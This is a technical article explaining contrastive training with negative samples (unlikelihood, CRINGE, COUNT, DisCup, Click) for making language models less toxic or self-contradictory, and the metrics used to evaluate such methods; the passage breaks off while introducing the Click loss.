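# Contrastive learning with negative samples for keeping language models away from undesired text

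## How negative samples are used in training and how the results are measured

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It learns these probabilities from large collections of human writing, which contain insults, contradictions and false statements, so it learns to produce them too. Contrastive learning with negative samples is a family of training methods that make such text less probable by giving the model examples of what it should not write. Researchers call an example with the unwanted attribute a negative sample and an example without it a positive sample. A contrastive loss is a number that training reduces, calculated from how the model scores positive samples relative to negative ones. Researchers have used such losses against toxic replies, contradictions in dialogue and summaries that misstate their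 source. Many of the founding experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models with fewer than three billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

### Probabilities and the standard loss

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network computes a score $s_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary $V$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

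$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(s_{x_t})}{\sum_{i \in V} \exp(s_i)}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose that after the words "You are a", a model gives "friend" a probability of 0.4, "fool" 0.3, "genius" 0.2 and "table" 0.1. "Fool" is the negative token.

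Standard training minimises the negative log-likelihood, $-\log P(x)$, of the training texts. If a training text continues with "friend", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.4, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92. Each training step raises the logit of the observed token in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. Here the push is 0.6 upward for "friend", and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 downward for "fool", "genius" and "table".

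"Fool" and "genius" both become less probable in this step, but only because neither is "friend". The loss does not mark one as an insult and the other as a compliment. Training on clean text alone therefore gives no direct signal about what to avoid. If the clean data also contain nothing like a hostile prompt, the probabilities after such a prompt change only as a side effect of training on other text. In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe standard training as treating all data as positive examples, and argue that a relatively small amount of negative data can fix problems that remain even with very large amounts of positive data.

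In *CLICK*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) further trained BlenderBot, a chatbot with 365 million parameters, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. When they used only the non-toxic part of the data, the estimated chance that the model would produce at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts at a prompt was still 45%. With their contrastive loss, which also uses negative samples, it was 8.4%. Using negative samples did not guarantee a large improvement, since two earlier losses that also used them scored 45.3% and 43.7%.

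More recent evidence is consistent with this. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested newer models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Light fine-tuning on clean continuations of toxic prompts removed less toxicity than activation steering, which uses both toxic and non-toxic sentences to shift a model's internal values during generation. The two approaches differ in more than their use of toxic examples, so the result is suggestive at best.

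### The common form of the objectives

Most contrastive objectives for this purpose fit one template:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attract}}$$

The first part of the training objective is the ordinary language-modelling loss on positive samples. The repelling term grows when the model assigns high probability to a negative sample, and the attracting term grows when it assigns low probability to acceptable text. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. Some objectives have no separate attracting term, and others merge the two by penalising the difference between the scores of a negative and a positive sample.

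The example shows why a repelling term isn't enough on its own. If training drives the probability of "fool" to zero, its 0.3 might spread over the other words in proportion, giving "friend" 0.57, "genius" 0.29 and "table" 0.14. Or all of it might go to "table", making it as probable as "friend". A term that depends only on the probability of "fool" has the same value in both cases. Both outcomes lie in the model's hypothesis space, the set of output distributions it could learn, so something else in the loss has to favour the sensible one. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the language-modelling loss as a regulariser that preserves the model's general ability to write.

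Researchers choose the weights by experiment. Zheng and colleagues tried different values of $\alpha$ and chose 0.5 for toxicity and 0.1 for steering sentiment. Adolphs and colleagues found that removing contradictions sometimes worsened the model's performance on other dialogue data, and they name $\alpha$ as one way to control that trade-off.

Negative samples come from several places:

- People label existing text, as with the crowdworkers who marked toxic comments and contradictory replies for the datasets that Adolphs and colleagues used.
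- The model writes its own continuations and a classifier sorts them, which is how Zheng and colleagues built up to five positive–negative pairs per prompt from 20 samples.
- A language model rewrites harmless text as toxic text on request.
- A program or a model edits a good text, for example by swapping names or replacing selected words.
- A second model trained on undesired text supplies a whole distribution to move away from, instead of individual examples.

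Synthesised negatives are negatives that a model or a rule produces. Their usefulness depends a good deal on how closely they resemble the positives. In *Contrastive Learning for Inference in Dialogue*, Ishii, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models to infer what a speaker in a conversation implies. They note that a model may learn little from the easiest negatives to obtain, other answers in the same training batch, because these are so unlike the correct answer. They therefore also tried hard negatives, which resemble the positive except in the undesired attribute. They made these by computing how much the probability of each word in the correct answer depended on the dialogue, then replacing the words whose probability depended on it most with alternatives from another model.

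### Divergence between distributions

When the negative is a whole distribution, the loss needs a number for how different two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the distributions. Let $P$ be the example model and $Q$ the version in which "fool" has probability 0 and the other words share its 0.3 in proportion to their probabilities in $P$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is 0.36, but $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite because "fool" has probability 0.3 in $P$ and 0 in $Q$.

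The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The JS divergence is symmetric. It cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, because $M$ is everywhere at least half of $P$ and half of $Q$, so no ratio inside the logarithms exceeds 2. For the two distributions above, it is 0.12. The bound matters most for repelling terms, because a loss that subtracts a KL divergence can keep falling without limit as the model moves away from the undesired distribution, while subtracting a JS divergence can lower the loss by at most 0.69 at each position.

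### Toxicity classifiers

Researchers usually measure toxicity by running the model's outputs through a classifier, a second model that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Texts that score at or above a threshold, often 0.5, count as toxic. The most widely used classifier has been Perspective API, a free web service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Others include the open-source Detoxify and classifiers built on the language encoder RoBERTa.

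A model can easily get a low toxicity score by giving empty or nonsensical replies, such as "You are a table". A toxicity score therefore means little without a measure of the quality of the replies.

Using the same classifier in training and evaluation also risks circularity, because a model that picks up the classifier's mistakes still scores well. In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs and colleagues used one safety classifier both to label the model's outputs during training and to grade the finished model, which scored 99.9% safe. A second test with Perspective API supported the result, but it was only partly independent. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Perspective grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia, and the training data in *The Cringe Loss* included toxic Wikipedia comments from that same collaboration. Hartmann and colleagues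 also reviewed 241 papers and describe how Perspective was used to label training data, filter training corpora and then grade the resulting models.

These mistakes are systematic. Perspective and similar classifiers respond strongly to surface features, so they over-flag African-American English and reclaimed slurs and miss hatred that uses no offensive words. The problem becomes more serious as models improve. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that, once strong detoxification measures were in place, human raters considered most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be false alarms. Further reductions in the automatic score may then come from losing harmless text. Classifiers can also overstate a method's success. In *DSCD* (2025), the measured success of a detoxification method fell when the language model GPT-4o replaced a RoBERTa classifier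 as grader, apparently because the smaller classifier reacted more to particular words than to meaning.

The choice of classifier can change the measured results. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, scored the responses of five older models with the classifiers of four safety benchmarks. They measured agreement between classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Most pairs stayed below 0.20, and the best reached 0.384. Some disagreement is expected, since one classifier detects refusals and another detects compliance with harmful instructions. But Perspective and a RoBERTa classifier for toxic language, which are designed to detect much the same thing, reached only 0.331. The results also varied with the task. On toxic prompts, 5.9% of the outputs of Mistral-7B-Instruct counted as toxic when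 the model answered them directly, and 24.4% when it summarised them.

Scores from different years may not be comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving the versions numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of 100,000 prompts, with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of the service. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the older measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed baseline. They do not consider Detoxify an adequate successor, because it was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.

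### One reply or twenty-five

Even with a perfect classifier, two common ways of reporting the result give very different impressions. Adolphs and colleagues report the share of replies that are safe. Zheng and colleagues draw 25 replies to each prompt and report how often at least one is toxic. If every reply is safe with probability 0.99 and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 is

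$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22$$

If 99% of a model's replies are safe, the chance that at least one of 25 independent replies is toxic is 22%. That chance rises to 72% if 95% of replies are safe and falls to 2.5% if 99.9% are.

The conversion is not exact for real models, because some prompts produce toxic replies more often than others. If 1% of prompts always produced a toxic reply and the rest never did, the model would again be 99% safe per reply, but only 1% of prompts would yield a toxic reply in 25 attempts. If replies to each prompt are sampled independently, a model that is 99% safe per reply could produce at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts for anywhere from 1% to 22% of prompts. Conversely, the 8.4% that Zheng and colleagues report could correspond to a toxic share per reply of between 0.35% and 8.4%. The two papers' headline numbers cannot be compared without the underlying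 data.

A related measure is expected maximum toxicity, which *UniDetox* (2025) defines as the highest Detoxify score over 25 continuations of a prompt. Because it uses the score itself instead of a yes-or-no verdict, it should distinguish a mildly rude reply from a vicious one, but it may not distinguish between texts at the top of the scale. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) shows that Detoxify gives varied toxic texts scores within 0.003 of each other, just below the maximum of 1, so the measure can miss an improvement from very toxic to somewhat less toxic.

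### Fluency and diversity

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is, and the usual stand-in for it is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means each token was about as hard for the scoring model to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options. Researchers normally compute perplexity with a different model from the one being tested, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own output. Zheng and colleagues scored their 365-million-parameter chatbot with a 1.4-billion-parameter version.

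*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends perplexity only as a supporting measure, because a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. Text with low perplexity, meaning it is predictable, may not be fluent either. Macocco and colleagues compared 48 combinations of models and methods for adding a topic to the output or removing it, and found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency as judged by another language model. A string that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.31. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. This finding depends heavily on steering methods that make models repeat themselves, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would detect subtler damage.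 They think perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models with one another.

Lower perplexity does not always mean better text. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) reports a perplexity of 23.69 for human-written text and 9.03 for text from Mistral-7B. Detoxification can also raise perplexity without making the text less fluent. In the example, "fool" has a perplexity of 3.3 and "genius" 5, so if training replaces the insult with the compliment, perplexity under the original model goes up, although the sentence is just as grammatical. A small rise after detoxification therefore does not prove that the training did damage.

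Counts of distinct n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, help expose repetition. The usual measure, Dist-n, is the number of distinct n-grams across a prompt's 25 replies divided by text length. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the GeDi method reduced toxicity to 18.7% at a moderate perplexity of 7.10, but its replies were much alike, with a Dist-2 of 0.14 against 0.40 for training on clean text alone. Diversity alone is no better a guide than perplexity alone, since random words would score very well on it. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two by dividing the square of Dist-2 by the logarithm of perplexity, so that both repetition and incoherence lower the score.

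### Relevance

A reply can be safe, fluent and varied and still have nothing to do with the prompt. One check is to measure its word overlap with a reference reply written by a person. F1 overlap is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's reply. Adolphs and colleagues used it to check that their models were not just giving safe but generic answers. F1 was 16.6 out of 100 after training, against 15.9 for the untrained baseline. However, they computed F1 on ordinary conversations and safety on toxic prompts, so the F1 score does not cover replies to toxic prompts, such as one they print that offers sympathy and then asks whether the user has any pets.

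Overlap is also a crude measure of meaning. If the reference is "You are a friend", then "You are a fool" shares three of its four words and scores 0.75, while "What a genius you are" scores 0.67. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) tested a similar measure, the overlap of character sequences with a reference, on 16,600 machine rewrites of toxic sentences in nine languages. Previous work had used this measure as a proxy for fluency, but its correlation with human fluency ratings was near zero in English and four other languages.

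Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning, regardless of their wording. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Macocco and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between this measure and a language model's ratings of whether a reply followed its instruction. But texts that repeat the prompt's words score high whether or not they answer it, as did one model's refusal to "Tell a secret" because it mentioned secrets. The weakness is more obvious in rewriting tasks, where a toxic sentence that the system leaves unchanged gets a perfect similarity score.

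### Human comparison

Because of these problems, many papers add human judgments. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), annotators typically judge whether a detoxified text is non-toxic, keeps the original meaning, and reads naturally. For open-ended replies, annotators often see two outputs side by side. Zheng and colleagues had three people compare replies to 100 prompts for toxicity, fluency and relevance. The annotators found the new method less toxic than its competitors, but their preferences on fluency split about evenly. Agreement among them was only fair to moderate.

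Samples of this size are also poorly suited to measuring rare events. If 1% of a model's replies are toxic, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. People comparing replies can tell when they have become dull or irrelevant, but can hardly distinguish a model that is 99% safe from one that is 99.9% safe.

Language models now do much of this judging, which makes larger samples affordable. Macocco and colleagues checked their judge against their own ratings, using a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. Agreement was 0.86 on toxicity and 0.62 on fluency, but 0.46 on whether a reply followed its instruction, because the judge often accepted replies that merely elaborated on the prompt. Protasov and colleagues found that the best judge varied with the language and the question. GPT-4.1-mini did well on toxicity in all nine languages. On how well a rewrite kept the original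 meaning, embedding similarity matched human ratings better than general-purpose language models did in six of the nine.

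## Penalising single tokens: unlikelihood training and the CRINGE loss

The simplest repelling term acts on one token at a time. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the version from which most later work starts. For each negative token $x^-_t$ at position $t$, their method adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(x^-_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

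The loss is zero when the model gives the token no probability, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The name "unlikelihood" refers to $1 - p$, the total probability of all the other tokens.

In the example, "fool" has a probability of 0.3 after "You are a", so the loss is $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.357. One gradient step with a step size of 1 lowers the logit of "fool" by 0.3. It raises the other logits by the same total, divided in proportion to their probabilities: 0.171 for "friend", 0.086 for "genius" and 0.043 for "table". The probability of "fool" falls from 0.30 to 0.22, and that of "friend" rises from 0.40 to 0.47. "Table" also rises slightly, from 0.100 to 0.102, although it makes no sense in the sentence.

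### From repetition to contradiction

Welleck and colleagues developed the loss to reduce repetition. Language models of the time often fell into loops when they always chose the most probable next token. In 100-token continuations by a model trained on Wikipedia articles, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. No human labels are needed, because the negative tokens are the words that have already appeared in the text, except for the correct next word. Penalising them reduced the share of repeats to 28.3%. Welleck and colleagues then had the model write continuations during training and penalised the tokens in repeated sequences. After 1,500 further updates, about half of which used this penalty, the share fell to 5.8%. Perplexity rose only from 25.64 to 26.72, and crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the original's in 82% of comparisons.

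Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the same loss to replies that people had labelled as contradicting something the speaker said earlier. No rule can pick out the wrong word in such a reply, so they penalised every token in it. Before this training, contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5, well below the 36.7 of neutral replies. Li and colleagues think this was because a contradiction repeats many of the words it contradicts. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, but that of neutral replies only to 39.4 and that of ordinary dialogue only from 11.4 to 11.9.

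The effect was much smaller when the model saw a whole conversation instead of a single preceding sentence, with the perplexity of contradictions rising from 35.9 to 63.5. These perplexities measure how the model scores sentences it is given, so they are only indirect evidence of how often it contradicts itself in its own replies.

### Where the lost probability goes

An unlikelihood penalty takes probability from the negative token but does not control which tokens receive it. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divide the vocabulary at each position into the correct token, the negative tokens and the irrelevant rest. They object that unlikelihood training promotes irrelevant tokens, such as "table" in the example.

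The gains are proportional to existing probabilities, so they go mostly to tokens the model already favours. If "friend" held nearly all of the remaining probability, "table" would even lose a little. Training also normally includes the standard loss. Welleck and colleagues show that if the two losses apply at the same position with equal weight, irrelevant logits rise only when the negative token's probability exceeds 0.5. With "friend" as the correct token and "fool" as the negative, the logit of "table" falls by 0.057 times the step size, compared with 0.1 under the standard loss alone. The objection is stronger for toxic replies, because the positive and negative samples are then separate texts, with no correct token at the same position to take up the probability.

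Jiang and colleagues also point out that the penalties can interfere with one another when a position has several negative tokens. If one of these tokens has a probability above 0.5, its penalty raises the logits of the others by more than their own penalties lower them.

Their alternative, the contrastive token loss, compares the negative tokens directly with the correct one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{x^-} \exp(s_{x^-} - s_{x^+})\Bigr)$$

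Here $s_{x^+}$ is the logit of the correct token, and the sum runs over the negative tokens, which were the preceding 60 tokens in the main experiment. The loss depends only on differences between these logits, so it leaves the logits of irrelevant tokens unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues tested the contrastive loss on GPT-2 small. With standard training, 50.9% of four-token sequences in the model's continuations were repeats. Penalising earlier tokens with unlikelihood reduced this to 33.9%, and adding the penalty on generated continuations reduced it to 14.4%. The contrastive loss reduced it to 0.8%, slightly below the 1.1% of human text. Perplexity on passages of 512 tokens was about the same for all the methods. On passages of 50 tokens, however, the contrastive loss raised it from 25.95 to 64.01, compared with 26.63 for the simpler form of unlikelihood. The contrastive loss therefore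 changed the model's predictions substantially, even though it may leave irrelevant logits unchanged in a single step.

Grammar gives a cleaner comparison, because a rule can supply both the right word and the wrong one. In "The author that the guards like laughs", the wrong word is "laugh". Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, trained a small recurrent network on such pairs with several losses. The best overall was a margin loss on the two words:

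$$\max\bigl(0,\; \delta - [\log p(\text{right}) - \log p(\text{wrong})]\bigr)$$

With $\delta = 10$, this loss becomes zero once the right word is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. On verbs separated from their subject by a long verb phrase, accuracy was 82.2% with standard training, 90.0% with unlikelihood and 99.0% with the margin loss, and the two added losses left perplexity almost equal. Unlikelihood worked only with a weight of 1,000. Noji and Takamura do not explain why, but a possible reason is that its gradient on a negative token's logit equals the token's probability, so a wrong word with a probability of 0.001 barely moves. The margin loss keeps a constant gradient until the gap between the two words is large enough.

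Both of these contrastive losses require the correct token for each position. Toxic replies lack this information because nobody has written down what should replace each word.

### The CRINGE loss

Adolphs and colleagues get around this by taking the positive token from the model itself. Their method, CRINGE, is short for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". For each token in a negative sample, training proceeds as follows:

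1. The model reads the text up to that point and computes a logit for every possible next token.
2. The algorithm sets the negative token aside and keeps the $k$ remaining tokens with the highest logits. Adolphs and colleagues used $k = 5$.
3. It samples one of these, with probabilities given by a softmax over their logits, as a stand-in for the missing positive token.
4. It applies a contrastive loss to the two logits:

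$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CR}} = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(s_{\text{neg}} - s_{\text{pos}})\bigr)$$

Positive samples keep the standard loss, and a weight $\alpha$ sets how much the negative samples count.

Suppose the algorithm samples "friend" as the stand-in for "fool". "Friend" has probability 0.4 and "fool" has 0.3, so the loss is $\ln 1.75$, or 0.560. The update raises the logit of "friend" and lowers that of "fool", each by 0.429 times the step size, and leaves the other logits unchanged. With a step size of 1, the probability of "friend" rises to 0.55 and that of "fool" falls to 0.18. "Table" drops from 0.10 to 0.09 because the probabilities must add up to 1.

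Only the cut-off at $k$ protects against irrelevant tokens. If $k$ were 3, "table" would be among the candidates in this four-word vocabulary. The algorithm would sample it one time in seven and then raise its logit by 0.75 times the step size. The average increase would be 0.107 times the step size, more than twice what "table" gets from unlikelihood. With $k = 2$, it gets no increase. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so the top five should exclude nearly all nonsense, but only if the model is already good. Adolphs and colleagues list this as an assumption of the method.

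These steps don't check whether the stand-in token is acceptable. After a hostile prompt, the model's five most probable tokens may include several insults, so the loss can raise the probability of one insult while lowering that of another.

### Generating, classifying and retraining

Training on its own mistakes can improve the model further. After training on the original data, the model writes replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels each reply as positive or negative, and training starts again on the enlarged dataset. This should give more useful negatives than human text alone, since the model may never have been likely to produce many of the toxic comments that people write. It may also catch insults that the first round made more likely. Adolphs and colleagues tried one and two rounds of training and report that two can already improve performance significantly.

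The safety and contradiction tests used a version of BlenderBot with 400 million parameters. The safety test used toxic comments from Wikipedia as prompts, and the contradiction test used dialogues that people had labelled. One competing method, from *DIRECTOR* (2022), adds a second output layer that classifies each possible next token as wanted or unwanted, then combines these classifications with the usual probabilities during generation. F1 measures word overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation.

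| Method | Safe replies (safety classifier) | Safe replies (Perspective) | F1 in safety test | Consistent replies | F1 in contradiction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| *DIRECTOR* | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

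The fairest comparison of the losses themselves is between unlikelihood, at 86.7% safe, and one round of CRINGE, at 94.5%. CRINGE's 99.9% also reflects the second round of training, which unlikelihood did not get in this test, although Welleck and colleagues had shown that unlikelihood can also train on a model's own output. One round of CRINGE was no safer than *DIRECTOR*, but it needs no change to the model's architecture.

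The second round also had an advantage in the grading, because the safety classifier used for grading had also labelled its training replies. With Perspective API as the grader, two-round CRINGE still scored 99.9%, but the differences between methods were smaller. Unlikelihood was 6 points behind instead of 13, and *DIRECTOR* scored 100% on the test prompts. On a validation set, however, *DIRECTOR* scored 97.7% and two-round CRINGE scored 99.6%, so it is unclear which of these two is safer.

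The gains in consistency were smaller. Unlikelihood training already produced consistent replies 92.3% of the time, and two rounds of CRINGE training reached 96.5%. A trained classifier again labelled the replies.

In a third experiment, Adolphs and colleagues tried to improve general quality rather than correct specific faults. They used about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad, and trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters that could consult a search engine. On topics that occurred in training, F1 was 14.7 for the base model, 16.8 with unlikelihood, 17.5 after one round of CRINGE and 18.0 after two. On new topics, F1 was 18.5 with unlikelihood, 18.4 after one round of CRINGE and 17.8 after two. The second round also raised the perplexity of human replies on new topics from 9.6 to 11.6. Adolphs and colleagues suspect overfitting.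 If so, repeated training on a model's own replies to a fixed set of prompts does harm that would not show up in a test on similar prompts.

### Which words are to blame

A label such as "toxic" usually applies to a whole reply, but these losses act on single tokens. In "You are a fool", only the last word is offensive, but unlikelihood training penalises all four. It may even push harder on the harmless words, because the push on a token equals its probability. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 after "You" and later gives "fool" 0.3, "are" gets twice the push. CRINGE has the same tendency, since its push grows with the negative token's lead over the stand-in. Both losses therefore act most strongly on the predictable words of a toxic reply, which are often harmless.

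Positive samples counteract this, because they contain the same common words. Suppose every training text continues "You" with "are", and half the texts are toxic. The combined loss at that position is $-\log p - \alpha \log(1 - p)$, which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the model would learn to give "are" a probability of 0.5, even though no text in the data has any other word there. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability would be 0.91. The probability of "fool", which occurs only in the toxic texts, approaches zero in either case. Over many examples, training can thus separate toxic words from harmless ones, but it also lowers the probability of the harmless ones, more so when $\alpha$ is larger. This is a good reason to keep $\alpha$ low, although doing so also weakens the effect on the toxic words.

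The conflict is sharpest when the positive and negative samples are nearly identical. Abdollah Pour, Farinneya and colleagues (2023), in *COUNT*, trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The model they started from, BART, had learned to reproduce its input, so they wanted to penalise copying the toxic sentence. But a good rewrite keeps most of the original words, and an unlikelihood penalty on the copy works against those words too. They therefore put the probabilities of both sentences into one ratio:

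$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COUNT}} = -\log \frac{P(\text{rewrite})}{P(\text{rewrite}) + P(\text{copy})}$$

If the copy is "You are a fool" and the rewrite is "You are a friend", the probability of "You are a" appears in every term and cancels. This leaves $-\ln(0.4/0.7)$, or 0.560, the same value CRINGE gives when it samples "friend". The cancellation is exact because the sentences differ only in their last word. When sentences differ earlier, the shared words that follow have different contexts and usually different probabilities, so the cancellation is only approximate.

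On a small dataset of Reddit comments, the non-toxicity score of the rewrites was 0.69 with standard training, 0.80 with unlikelihood and 0.85 with the ratio. Similarity to the original fell from 0.91 to 0.85, which is partly unavoidable because the toxic part has to be removed. On a larger dataset the differences were slight, and unlikelihood scored a little lower than standard training, at 0.87 against 0.89. Abdollah Pour and colleagues also found that models trained with the new loss sometimes replaced an offensive phrase with a vague pronoun, and automatic scores are unlikely to detect the meaning lost this way. Their method also needs a polite version of every toxic sentence, which is costly to collect.

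Another option is to score each token separately. The second output layer in *DIRECTOR* does this, and in one example from the paper it ranks the offensive word in a reply last. *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) uses a separate classifier during training. At each position, a frozen GPT-2 model supplies its most probable next tokens, and the classifier scores the text with each one added. Training then raises the probability of tokens that score well and applies an unlikelihood penalty to those that score badly. It updates only a short learned prefix, equivalent to about ten tokens.

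This identifies the tokens to penalise much more precisely, but most of the reduction in toxicity came from choosing good tokens rather than penalising bad ones. The average toxicity score was 0.108 for a prefix trained on clean text alone, 0.066 with the classifier but without the penalty, and 0.064 with both. The penalty helped more when Zhang and Song steered sentiment against the tone of the prompt, where it raised the share of positive continuations of negative prompts from 50% to 65%.

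### Use in pretraining and with preference pairs

Later researchers applied the penalty during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch and compared several ways of handling toxic sentences in the data. One method applied unlikelihood to every token of a sentence that a classifier scored as toxic. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the best trade-off came from conditional training, which places a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and starts generation with the "good" marker. It reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of these experiments, reports that unlikelihood had one advantage, greater robustness against prompts designed to provoke toxic text.

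Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, had a different reason for keeping toxic text in the training data: a model that has never seen such text is poor at recognising it. They continued pretraining OLMo, an open model with one billion parameters, on data that included toxic Reddit posts. In one version they applied unlikelihood to the toxic sentences, and in the other they masked the loss, so the model read these sentences as context but did not learn to predict them. Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the same posts in the standard way, and both wrote less toxic text.

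Unlikelihood training needed more care than masking. Wang and colleagues applied it only to sentences that the classifier scored above 0.99, because penalising less certain cases slightly worsened the model. Even so, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for masking. They suggest that the penalty had moved the model away from Reddit's style in general, which is another instance of the problem of blame. There was no difference on general text. Masking looks like the better choice in this setting, but the starting model had seen very little toxic text. Masking does not penalise toxic tokens, so it cannot be expected to remove toxic behaviour that a model has already learned.

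CRINGE itself developed in the direction of preference data, in which people say which of two answers is better instead of calling one answer bad. In Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, the first step is to compute how much more probable the model finds the better answer $y^w$ than the worse answer $y^l$ to a prompt $x$:

$$M = \log p(y^w \mid x) - \log p(y^l \mid x)$$

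The method then multiplies the whole CRINGE loss for the pair by

$$g = \sigma\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and $b$ and $\tau$ set where and how sharply the weight falls. If the better answer is already far more probable, $g$ is close to zero and the pair hardly affects training. The penalty still falls on single tokens, but a comparison of whole answers now decides how much it counts.

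Xu and colleagues compared the original CRINGE loss with the pairwise version on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. A language model judged its answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. The original loss won 47.7% of comparisons and the pairwise version 54.7%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), by then a standard method for learning from pairs, won 50.2%. The pairwise version's lead over DPO came partly from a second round of generating and labelling answers. With a second round, DPO won 53.6%, and the remaining gap of 1.1 points could easily be chance with 805 instructions. The test measured general helpfulness, so it does not show which method is better at preventing toxic replies.

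## Ranking whole continuations: the Click method

Penalizing individual tokens in a toxic reply also makes its harmless words less likely. Click (Zheng et al., 2023) compares whole replies instead. Its loss falls to zero once a toxic reply is much less probable than a harmless reply to the same prompt, regardless of which words account for the difference.

Training has four steps:

1. The model writes 20 continuations of each prompt.
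2. A classifier labels each continuation as positive or negative.
3. The algorithm pairs negatives with positives, making at most five pairs per prompt.
4. The model trains on the ordinary language-modelling loss for clean text plus a contrastive loss for the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma + \log P(y^- \mid x) - \log P(y^+ \mid x)\bigr)$$

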